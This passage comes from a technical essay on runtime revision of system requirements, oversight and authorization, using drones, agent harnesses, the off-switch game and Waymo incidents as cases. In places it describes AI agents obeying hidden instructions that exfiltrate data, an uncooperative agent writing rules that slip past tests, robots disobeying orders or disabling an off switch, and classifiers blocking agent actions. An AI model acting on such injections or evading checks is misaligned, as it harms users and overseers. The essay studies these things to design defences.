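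| Georgescu and colleagues | Assumptions, guarantees and a recorded violation | Some controller can meet the new guarantees if the new assumptions hold | Too slow to use during operation | Which guarantee matters most |
| Andrew and colleagues | A model of the degraded system, and one time limit to change | The limit is the shortest that holds in the model, if the search for violations is long enough | Meant for the design phase | Whether the new limit is acceptable |
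| Babikian and colleagues | Recorded runs, and a requirement that some of them violate | The new requirement holds in every recorded run | About 4 hours for the whole experiment | Whether the requirement is at fault, and which repair to accept |

None of these guarantees covers whether the new requirement still serves its purpose. They also apply only to the model or recordings the method used, so a candidate requirement still needs testing before it becomes permanent.

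### Why the smallest change may not be the safest

The mine pump shows what can go wrong when a program measures only logical change. The controller must turn the pump on when the water is high and turn it off when there is methane, because a running pump could ignite the gas. Its specification assumes high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the controller can't satisfy both rules.

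Deleting formulas leads to two possible repairs. Deleting the methane rule produces a controller that runs the pump all the time, while deleting the water rule produces one that never runs it. Neither set of remaining rules is logically stronger than the other. Georgescu and colleagues point out that if the formulas used the letters a, b and c instead of "high water", "methane" and "pump", nothing in them would favor either repair. Anyone who knows that methane explodes would keep the methane rule.

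They also describe a better repair, which keeps the methane rule and requires the pump to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. This changes the controller's duties only in the situation nobody had expected.

But according to the full listing of its result, their program kept the water rule intact and added an exception to the methane rule for moments when methane and high water are both present. Another rule requires the pump to turn off after methane appears, but sets no deadline. The new specification also assumes that high water and methane never coincide while the pump is running. The controller could itself make that assumption false by turning the pump on.

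Georgescu and colleagues count this result as a success because it preserves more of the original guarantees than either deletion does. They add that it avoids asking anyone to choose between the rules. But the exception allows the pump to run in exactly the conditions where it could cause an explosion. A person should have chosen between the rules, and the program's ranking hid that there was a choice to make.

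Numerical methods can lead to the same mistake when several requirements compete. Suppose the hospital robot must deliver meals within 10 minutes and stay at least 1 meter away from people, and a corridor becomes too crowded for it to do both. The robot could reduce the minimum distance to 0.8 meters (a 20% change) or extend the time limit to 14 minutes (a 40% change). A program that minimized the percentage change would send the robot closer to people.

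One remedy is to weight each change by the harm it could do. If a 1% loss of distance is ten times as harmful as a 1% increase in delivery time, reducing the distance scores 20 × 10 = 200 and extending the time limit scores 40, so the program extends the time limit. Georgescu and colleagues suggest adding priorities or weights to their own method in future work, but warn that an industrial system may have too many guarantees for the people involved to rank them sensibly.

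A simpler remedy is to mark a few requirements as invariants before the search begins, as in RELAX. If the methane rule were an invariant, the program would have to weaken the water rule instead. The designers would need to protect the rule's assumptions as well as its wording, so that the controller couldn't escape the rule by making an assumption false.

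## Testing a revision before it becomes permanent

A sound revision to a requirement can still cause a failure when it takes effect, because a running system is usually partway through a task. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) describes a drone that patrols the left side of a map and must stay out of a no-fly zone on the right. During the flight, its operators move the patrol to the right and the no-fly zone to the left. The two zones together cover the whole map, so the drone is now inside the new zone and cannot leave without entering the old one.

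### Switching while the system is running

Zudaire and colleagues handle such changes with dynamic controller update, in which a program computes the new control software and a safe way to switch to it. The program sets when the old requirements stop applying to the drone and when the new ones start. By default, the old requirements must apply at least until the new ones start. No software can satisfy that default when the no-fly zones conflict, but dropping it would let the drone do anything between the end of the old requirements and the start of the new ones. The operators therefore add a transition requirement that applies only during that gap. In this example, the drone must stay in two squares along the bottom edge of the map until the new requirements apply.

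In a real flight over a map of 163 squares, a laptop on the ground took 7.4 seconds to compute an update of this kind while a small quadcopter flew its old patrol. Because the drone keeps moving during the computation, the program has to find a safe transition from every state the drone might be in when it ends. Sometimes the drone has to wait before switching. In another example, a delivery drone is carrying two packages when a new requirement forbids it to carry three. Its next pick-up would break that limit, so it drops off both packages under the old plan before switching.

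Across four missions, the updates took between 2 and 37 seconds to compute, which is too slow for a car that has just driven onto snow. The algorithm in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) does much of the work before deployment by computing a safety controller for each basic requirement, then combines the relevant controllers at runtime.

An older approach is to wait until the system is idle. Kramer and Magee (1990) laid the groundwork in *The evolving philosophers problem* with a model for changing software while it runs. A component is quiescent, roughly speaking, when it is not involved in any interaction, and engineers can then change it without interrupting anything. The hospital robot, for example, could wait until it is between deliveries to adopt a new time limit. Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, in *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of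 Controllers*, object that this approach assumes the system will reach a safe state by itself, which a busy system may never do. Dynamic controller update instead steers the system to a safe state.

A switch can also leave a duty unfinished. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) gives the example of a satellite that collects measurements from base stations on Mars and sends each station instructions in return. If one station breaks down, the satellite waits forever for its data, so the satellite needs new requirements that leave that station out. But another station may already have sent a measurement and be waiting for instructions, which a satellite that started afresh would never send. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore require the new software to complete whatever the old requirements had left open. Zudaire and colleagues instead let their drone drop unfinished deliveries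 at the switch by default, because an emergency may be a good reason to abandon a delivery. Operators can add a requirement to complete them.

### Monitoring across a change

A change mid-task also makes it unclear which version of a requirement applies. Suppose an underwater vehicle has 5 seconds to regain sight of the pipeline after losing it. Four seconds after a loss, its software raises the limit to 15 seconds, and the vehicle regains sight at 9 seconds. It has violated the old limit and met the new one. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) judges each duty by the version in force when the duty began, so this run counts as a violation. Otherwise, a system could avoid a violation by loosening the limit just before missing it. The vehicle should not make a dangerous dive just to meet the old limit, though. It can act on the new limit and log one violation of the old one.

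A monitor also needs to keep track of where it is in a sequence when the requirements change. In *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023) worked with body sensors that report a patient's vital signs to a hub. When the hub requests data, the thermometer must reply within 2 seconds, followed by the pulse sensor. Suppose the thermometer has just replied when staff add a glucose sensor. A restarted monitor would have no record of the request or the reply, and would check nothing until the next cycle began. Carwehl and colleagues' monitor adds the glucose reply to the end of its list of expected replies and continues from where it was. It puts the change in the same queue as the sensor events, so the monitor never changes while it is processing an event.

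On a small Arduino computer, changing the monitor took 1.01 milliseconds and replacing it took 5.11 milliseconds. Saving 4 milliseconds matters little when the limit is 2 seconds, so the main benefit is that no cycle goes unchecked. Unlike Lanotte's rule, this method applies a changed limit to duties already in progress, so shortening a limit can put the system in violation immediately. A person still decides what the new requirement should be. The demonstration covered only one requirement and five changes, and Carwehl and colleagues had no independent standard for checking the monitor's verdicts after a change.

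A software update can also disable a monitor without changing the requirement. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (Bernabei and Pugliese, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that checks whether a system encrypts each message before sending it. The monitor looks for an action called "Encryptor", so if an update renames that action "CryptoEngine", the monitor no longer recognizes the encryption. Bernabei and Pugliese propose matching old and new actions by the steps that usually come before and after them. They treat a match only as a candidate, which is wise because a new step that compressed the message without encrypting it could occupy the same position.

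### How the Self-Healing Harness tests a rule

A system can switch safely to a bad requirement, so a revision's effects also need testing. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a test for AI agents that write their own operating rules. The rules are instructions in ordinary language, such as "check a file's location before deleting it."

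An automated evaluator scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 after each turn. The harness tracks the trend in these scores, because a low score early in a long task may only mean that the task is unfinished. It flags a problem if ten scored steps pass without progress and the best score is still below 0.5, or if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best so far. If a closer check of the latest step also finds a fault, the harness saves the session for later tests. The agent can then read a notice about the problem and write a rule to prevent it.

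The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the saved sessions or the test, which are out of its reach in the same way as Exo's protected layer. Its new rule applies provisionally during the test. The harness replays up to three failure cases, which are sessions with the problem that prompted the rule, and up to two protected cases, in which the agent had done something well. It scores each replay on task completion, coherence, the choice of tools and the inputs to those tools. To become permanent, the rule must meet two conditions:

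- The target score rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failure case.
- No score in any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more.

Suppose an agent has deleted the wrong file and proposes the rule about checking locations. The harness replays two failure cases and two protected ones, with these results (all other scores stay the same):

| Replayed case | Score | Before | With the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
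| Failure 1 | Task completion (target) | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Failure 2 | Task completion (target) | 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| Protected 1 | Task completion | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Protected 2 | Choice of tools | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.07 |

The first failure case satisfies the first condition. The second protected case breaks the second condition, so the harness rejects the rule, even though the four changes average a gain of about 0.06. If the harness had happened to pick a different second protected case, it might have adopted the rule.

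When replay is impossible or inconclusive, the harness uses a forward trial. It keeps the rule in force for the next three sessions, then adopts it if the original problem stops or becomes at least 5 percentage points less frequent. A forward trial has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere.

### What the tests found

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, with and without the harness, which gave 16 pairs of runs. The tasks involved everyday apps, a command line, and customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness adopted 1,244 of them and rejected the rest.

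Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule fixed the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work. A test of only the original failure would have accepted all 211. This is the study's most useful finding because it doesn't depend on whether the harness improved the agents' overall results.

The true share of harmful rules could be higher or lower. Each test has only two protected cases, so the harness must have missed some damage. If a rule harms 10% of the things an agent does well, two randomly chosen cases reveal this only 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), and reaching 95% would take 29 cases. But agents don't behave identically each time, so some of the measured damage may have been due to chance. A full test compares four scores in each of five cases, for 20 comparisons. If each score had a 3% chance of falling by 0.05 through luck alone,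 a harmless rule would fail the test 46% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a repeated replay gives the same verdict.

Of the 1,244 adopted rules, 420 passed replay, the stricter test, and the other two-thirds passed only forward trials. On the command-line tasks, where replay was impossible, the harness adopted all 70 proposed rules.

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. In those two, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on the everyday-app tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra and from 0.669 to 0.701 on the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 5. The harness probably helps a little. Sixteen rises out of 16 would be very unlikely if it had no effect and the pairs were independent, but many pairs share the same tasks, so they are not independent.

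Even so, the test for new rules may not be the reason, because agents with the harness also received notices about their failures and the other agents did not. To isolate the test's effect, Tayebati and colleagues would have needed a third version that adopted every proposed rule without testing it. They designed this version but did not run it. Its results can't be estimated by adding the 211 bad rules to the harness's results, because an agent that kept an early bad rule would then meet different failures and propose different rules.

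The harness raised the cost of running the tasks from $177 to $304, an increase of 72%. Delay could be a bigger obstacle, because the agent waits for the evaluator after every turn. With GPT-5.6 Terra, an average attempt at an everyday-app task took 109 seconds with the harness and 17 seconds without it.

This kind of test depends on accurate scores, and the evaluator also made mistakes. During development, it marked agents down for using the harness's own tools, and 14% of the explanations the researchers sampled cited those tools as a problem. New instructions to the evaluator reduced that share to 0.17%.

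Tayebati and colleagues also assume a cooperative agent. An uncooperative one could keep its changes somewhere other than the rule files, or write a rule that does harm only in situations the saved sessions don't cover. A cooperative agent could also write such a rule by accident.

### When approved rules do harm together

In one run, the GPT-5.6 Luna agent got worse at the everyday-app tasks as its approved rules accumulated. The table compares it with the same model without the harness, from the first quarter of the tasks to the last.

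| | First quarter | Second | Third | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference from the harness | +0.017 | +0.009 | +0.006 | −0.016 |

Over the same period, the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70, and the text the model had to read per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the amount without the harness. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have competed for the model's attention, or that rules that worked separately may have given conflicting guidance when combined. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

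One run is weak evidence of a general problem. Tayebati and colleagues report this breakdown for five runs, and the scores trended upward in three. A decline as clear as Luna's would occur by chance about 2% of the time in a single run, or about 10% in at least one of five. GPT-5.6 Terra accumulated 47 rules on the same tasks and stayed ahead throughout. Still, if the decline was real, the harness had no reliable way to detect it.

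The system did check the whole set of rules by replaying the saved sessions with every active rule in force, and the check failed if any score dropped by 0.05 or more. This check had three weaknesses here. It covered only sessions saved after a failure, whereas the decline showed up across all the tasks. It looked for a large drop in a single session, but the decline was small and spread out. And if the cause was the agent having too many rules to search through, replaying an old session might not recreate the problem.

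A better check would run ordinary tasks with and without the accumulated rules and compare the average scores. Judging by the spread of Luna's results, detecting a loss of 0.016 would require roughly 150 tasks, each run four times with the rules and four times without. Limiting the number of active rules would take less work, but the harness set no limit.

### How much evidence a revision needs

Averages have the opposite weakness, because they can hide serious failures in a small group of cases. Suppose hospital staff must respond to at least 90% of alarms within a set time. A revised rule meets the time limit for 99% of routine alarms but only 40% of critical ones, which make up a tenth of the total. The average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40% = 93.1%, so the rule appears to pass. Lanotte therefore requires enough evidence for the critical cases alone as well as for the average. The designer has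 to define the critical cases before deployment, and no revision can change the definition.

Lanotte also counts only cases that arise after the system has selected a revision. A rule that an agent wrote in response to particular failures is likely to do well on those failures. The Self-Healing Harness tests a rule on the old failures, so it can show that the rule fixes them, but it gives weaker evidence about whether the rule will fix the next one.

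Fresh evidence takes time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is above 90%, when the observed rate is 95%, a standard bound known as Hoeffding's inequality requires

n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600 cases

If 5% of alarms are critical, collecting 600 critical alarms requires about 12,000 alarms in total. A busy hospital might produce that many, but an underwater vehicle that loses sight of its pipeline twice a day could not.

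Repeated revisions require even more test cases. If every test has a 5% chance of passing a bad revision, 100 bad proposals will produce about five bad requirements. Lanotte and Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, use a fixed error budget that all revisions share. For example, the first could use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. By the formula above, each halving adds about 140 cases to the next test. Each revision is therefore harder to justify than the last, which is a reasonable tradeoff for frequent change.

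Even then, the evidence describes the period in which the system collected it. Lanotte notes that applying it to the future also requires assuming that conditions will stay stable, and a system that is revising its requirements has usually just seen those conditions change.

### What cannot be replayed

Replay works best when the system's choices don't affect the conditions it faces. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026) uses it to test changes to software that chooses the quality of video sent over Starlink's satellite internet service. Each candidate change is a numbered patch of a permitted kind and is compared with the current version. The comparison is fair because the recorded connection would have had much the same gaps and slowdowns whichever video quality the software picked.

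If a car kept a 2-second following gap on a recorded drive, the recording shows only how other drivers behaved around that gap. At 1.5 seconds, fewer of them might have pulled in, and the driver ahead might have braked sooner. To test the shorter gap, engineers need a simulator that models those reactions, and the result depends on how accurately it does so.

Some replays fail for practical reasons. Tayebati and colleagues would have had to rebuild the whole computing environment for each replay of a command-line task. In the airline tasks, they set the length limit in the wrong units, so many replays ended before reaching the behavior in question.

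A forward trial is a poor substitute. If the harness has no record of earlier sessions, it uses a baseline of 100%, as if the original problem had occurred in all of them. A rule then passes if at least one of the next three sessions is free of the problem. If the problem occurs in half of all sessions, a rule that does nothing will pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Even with the true rate as the baseline, the useless rule would pass half the time.

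Forward trials also expose people to the rule before anyone knows it is safe. That may be acceptable for a rule about the order in which an agent searches files, but not for one that lets an agent email customers or a vehicle follow the car ahead more closely. For some requirements, a safer option is to keep the old requirement in force while monitoring the candidate and recording what its verdicts would have been, as Lanotte's system does. A hospital could test a new alarm threshold this way, because the patients' readings are the same whichever threshold the software applies. The method can't show what happens when a new requirement changes the system's own behavior.

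### Rollback and expiry dates

No test catches everything, so engineers need a way to withdraw a revision that turns out badly. This is easy when the revision is to the text of a requirement. The harness keeps its rules in separate files and leaves the model unchanged, so anyone can remove a rule and see which case and score justified it.

As with Exo, restoring the text does not undo what the system has already done. Rolling back also means switching again, with all the risks of the first switch. A drone, for example, may be somewhere its old software wasn't designed to handle. Zudaire and colleagues' drones carry a preset fallback controller, which takes over if something happens that the current controller has no response to. A system that is allowed to revise its requirements should have a similar fallback for a failed revision, and engineers should test that fallback from the states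 the revision can lead to.

Withdrawing one rule can weaken the evidence for rules added after it. The harness tests each new rule together with those already in force, so the evidence for the eleventh rule comes from an agent that was following the tenth. If the tenth turns out to be harmful and is withdrawn, the later rules need to be tested again without it.

An expiry date is for a revision that was right at first but that nobody remembers to remove. If the hospital robot gets a fifteen-minute limit because a lift is broken, the limit should end when the lift works again, or after a week if nobody reports the repair. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a similar review whenever an agent gets a new model. Workarounds for a weaker model, such as forced retries, can hold back a stronger one, so developers should measure the effect of each on real tasks and remove those that no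 longer help. It presents this advice as good practice, not as a tested finding.

Expiry would also keep rules from piling up. GPT-5.6 Luna's run on the everyday-app tasks adopted 78 rules over 672 attempts. If each had expired after 200 attempts, about 23 would have been active at a time instead of 70. Some of the expired rules would have been worth keeping, so an expired rule should be able to return by passing the test again.

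The tests themselves need the same attention. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes two ways a check can decay. A stale check starts to reject good work, which people notice and complain about. A hollow check still runs but no longer restricts anything, as would have happened to the encryption monitor if someone had silenced its alarms after the renaming. Nobody complains about a hollow check, so engineers have to look for it, for example by submitting a revision they know is bad and confirming that the check rejects it.

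A loosened limit can usually expire automatically, because the system then returns to a stricter and safer one. If someone tightened a limit, they had a reason, so it should stay in force until it is reviewed. The underwater vehicle is an exception because returning to the 5-second limit in murky water would force a dangerous dive, so its longer limit should last until the water clears rather than expire on a set date.

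## Who authorizes a revision while the system is running

A revision that passes its tests still needs an authorizer, the person, body or separate mechanism whose approval puts it into effect. Suppose the hospital robot calculates at noon that it needs fifteen minutes per delivery instead of ten. A supervisor could approve the longer limit before the robot uses it, or let the robot use it and reverse the change later if necessary. The hospital could also have decided in advance whether to allow the change, or assigned that decision to another program.

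*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) distinguishes people "in the loop", who help adapt the system, from people "on the loop", who watch it and step in only when needed. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022) reports that practitioners want people on the loop because people who take part in every adaptation become a bottleneck.

### Five arrangements

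| Arrangement | Delay before the change | What the authorizer knows | Who should answer for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic change within a permitted range | None beyond the calculation | What the designer foresaw before deployment | Whoever approved the range |
| Human consent first | Seconds to hours, and longer if requests queue | What the request shows | The person who consented, if the request gave them a fair chance to judge; otherwise the organization that designed it |
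| Human veto afterwards | None, but a bad change lasts until someone notices | The change and its first effects | The organization that has to keep watch |
| Separate automated authorizer | Usually less than a person needs | The records and rules its designers gave it | Whoever built and configured it |
| Refusal followed by a safe stop | No change takes place | Only that consent is missing | The operator, who must recover the system |

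Automatic change suits decisions that can't wait, such as those a car makes when it has just reached snow. The designer approved the range of allowed values months earlier, without seeing the road, so even the loosest value must be safe whenever the conditions for using it hold.

Letting people veto a change after it takes effect suits changes whose early effects they can tolerate or undo. If the robot extends its limit at noon and the supervisor checks in the evening, dozens of meals may already have arrived cold. If the supervisor doesn't reply, they may agree with the change or may not have read the message. The robot should therefore return to the old limit unless someone confirms the new one by a deadline.

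*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding tool in which a separate classifier reviews each action the agent proposes and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants one must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A similar design could handle revisions to a system's requirements. A program would approve ordinary revisions and refer the decision to a person after repeated refusals, but it could never approve a change to an invariant.

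*Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that several design their driverless vehicles to pull over if the vehicles can't reach remote staff in time. The report notes that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without help.

### When asking is worth the wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot gains by letting a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is good for the person but is unsure whether the plan is good.

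The same reasoning applies to a revision. Suppose one gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3, in whatever units the designer values, and rejecting it yields 0. The other options yield:

- Putting it into force at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Asking a perfect judge, who allows only good revisions: 0.7 × 10 = 7
- Asking a judge who is wrong 10% of the time: 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7

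Asking the imperfect judge is therefore better unless the penalty for waiting exceeds 5.7 − 1 = 4.7. The original game has no such penalty, but a designer has to include one. A few minutes' wait does little harm in the hospital robot's case, while a car on snow may crash before anyone answers.

The result also depends on p, the probability the system assigns to the revision being good. Putting the revision into force yields 30p − 20 on average, and asking the judge who errs 10% of the time yields 11p − 2. Asking is the best option when p is between about 18% and 95%. Below that range the system does better to reject the revision itself, and above it to adopt the revision itself, even if waiting for the judge causes no loss.

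Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse for a robot than acting without asking, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. But if the robot is certain, any chance of human error is a reason not to ask. Their example is a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

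This approach is weak because the system estimates p itself. A system that believes a revision is 99% likely to be good, when the true figure is 70%, will revise without asking and lose 4.7 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that an agent is hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. Designers should therefore compare the system's past estimates with how its revisions turned out, and require consent for some kinds of change however confident the system is.

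Another limitation of the model, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

### When a system should override the answer

A system might sometimes serve people better by disobeying their mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person wants. It proves that when the person is not perfectly rational, the best such robot achieves more for that person than one that follows every order, though it can do so only by sometimes disobeying. For example, if a passenger has asked for a long following distance ten times and then asks for a very short one, the last order may be a slip.

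The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some relevant considerations from the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had followed every order. For example, a car whose model covers travel time and collisions but not motion sickness may treat a passenger's requests for gentler driving as mistakes. Adding irrelevant considerations did less damage. The robot became more obedient but still did better than if it had followed every order.

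Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect a faulty model. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action if it had inferred what to do from that order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with incomplete models and did not hurt the others.

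A system often proposes a revision because it has encountered something its designers left out, so its model of people's wishes may be incomplete too. It should therefore accept a refusal. At worst, it loses the benefit of a good revision, which is tolerable as long as the old requirement is still safe to follow.

As with the road-surface labels, an answer that loosens a limit deserves more suspicion than one that tightens it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped on January 12, 2026, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and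 the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff give advice that the car's software can reject. In Austin, the software followed their advice when they wrongly answered "no". It would have been reasonable to require a second, independent "no" before the car moved.

### Whose consent counts

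The person who answers a request may not bear the risk. Suppose the hospital robot asks to pass people at 0.8 meters instead of 1 meter so that it can deliver on time. The hospital owns the robot, a contractor operates it, a nurse is waiting for the meals, and a patient on crutches is in the corridor. The nurse gains from the change, but the nurse's consent is not enough because the requirement protects the patient.

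A useful rule is that the people a requirement protects, or someone with a duty to represent them, should consent before it is loosened. A patient can agree to a late meal, but nobody can ask everyone who might walk down the corridor. The hospital's safety officer would have to decide for them, or the designer could make the distance requirement an invariant. On public roads, a regulator partly fills this role by approving the system before deployment.

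Bystanders may also want a requirement tightened. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours and that Waymo refused. The district represented the children at risk but had no veto. If every bystander had a veto, anyone could halt a service out of malice. Operators could instead be required to answer such requests by a deadline, and to pause the service in the meantime if a body such as a school district provides evidence of danger.

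The same division applies to an AI agent at work. An employee may use the agent, but the employer decides which files it can edit, and those files may contain customers' data. If an employee asks the agent to add a file to the approved list, only the employer can grant the request.

A request made in conversation may not show who is asking, because a language model receives user messages, emails, web pages and tool output as text. "The administrator has approved wider access" could come from the administrator, from a colleague at an unlocked computer or from a web page. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into the file it plans to send.

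Such attacks still work on some current models. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the model had full access, and in 5.8% when an automated reviewer checked its actions. None of the 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. Recent Claude models resisted almost all the attacks even without that mode, so the OpenAI figures are better evidence that a separate authorizer helps.

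Proof of who is approving a change has to come from outside the conversation, for example from a signed-in account and a button that the agent can't press. The agent's report that someone has approved the change should not count. Even a physical control may need such proof. Milli and colleagues note that a car should let its owner take over the driving, but not a child who turns on manual mode by accident.

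### The San Francisco power outage

Consent also takes people's time, and many systems may need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but in some cases they request confirmation from remote staff and wait for an answer before crossing. The cars were applying an existing rule, but a system that needed consent to revise one could face the same delay.

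Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

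Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car needing outside help to proceed. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. Waymo says some stops had causes other than waiting for confirmation, such as congestion, so the number due to waiting is unknown.

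The delays affected people who had no part in the arrangement. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that city staff had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can work when cars need help at different times, but in an outage many need it at once, and the queue grows if requests arrive even slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 65 arrive. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait two and a half minutes. Waiting cars can also block others. Stanford CIS, a center for the study of technology and law, noted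 that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if remote staff treat each car separately. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

Waymo made two main changes. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as having a blackout. In a regionwide outage, cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

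In effect, Waymo moved from having a person approve each crossing to having a person turn on a blackout setting when conditions call for it. The cars then act automatically within the setting's limits, so one human decision can replace hundreds. This should work well for intersections that are alike, but police were directing traffic at some, where a four-way stop is the wrong rule. The blackout setting should therefore not apply where the car detects an officer.

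The outage also shows that refusing to proceed is not always safe. A car that waits at an intersection avoids a collision but may block an ambulance. Designers should set a maximum wait, after which the car pulls over somewhere out of the way, as Waymo eventually directed its fleet to do.

### How carefully people review requests

A quick answer is useful only if the authorizer has considered the request. In *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Moreno and Garlan propose modeling people's part in an adaptation with three factors: opportunity, willingness and capability. They apply these factors to people who carry out changes, but the factors fit authorizers too. If a supervisor is at the desk 90% of the time, reads 80% of the requests that arrive then, and judges 90% of those correctly, only about 65% of requests get a considered and correct answer.

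Their example also shows that a human's change may be better than a faster automatic one. In a system that collects data from wind and solar plants, an operator can add a computer by hand and redistribute all the sensors among the machines. Software can add a computer faster, but it can attach only new sensors to it. The operator's solution uses the machines better, so it is preferable if the extra load will last long enough to make up for the delay.

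Data from coding agents suggest that the main problem is people's willingness to approve requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run commands or take similar steps. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

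The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and testers may take less care in a test environment than with their own code. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. But the gap is probably too large for these objections to reverse.

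The imperfect person in the off-switch game errs mostly when little is at stake. But Anthropic's testers usually missed commands that were clearly dangerous, so designers should not assume that people pay more attention when more is at stake.

Review can fail partly because of the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred, where the reviewer can miss a harmful action among hundreds of routine ones. Users respond by turning the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

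People review requests more carefully when they concern larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the difference must come from plans being easier to dislike, but it suggests that people can exercise judgment when requests are rare and meaningful. A proposal to change a requirement should therefore be more like a plan than a request to run a single command. If a system sends dozens of proposals a day, its permitted range is probably too narrow or its detector too sensitive.

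### What an approval request must show

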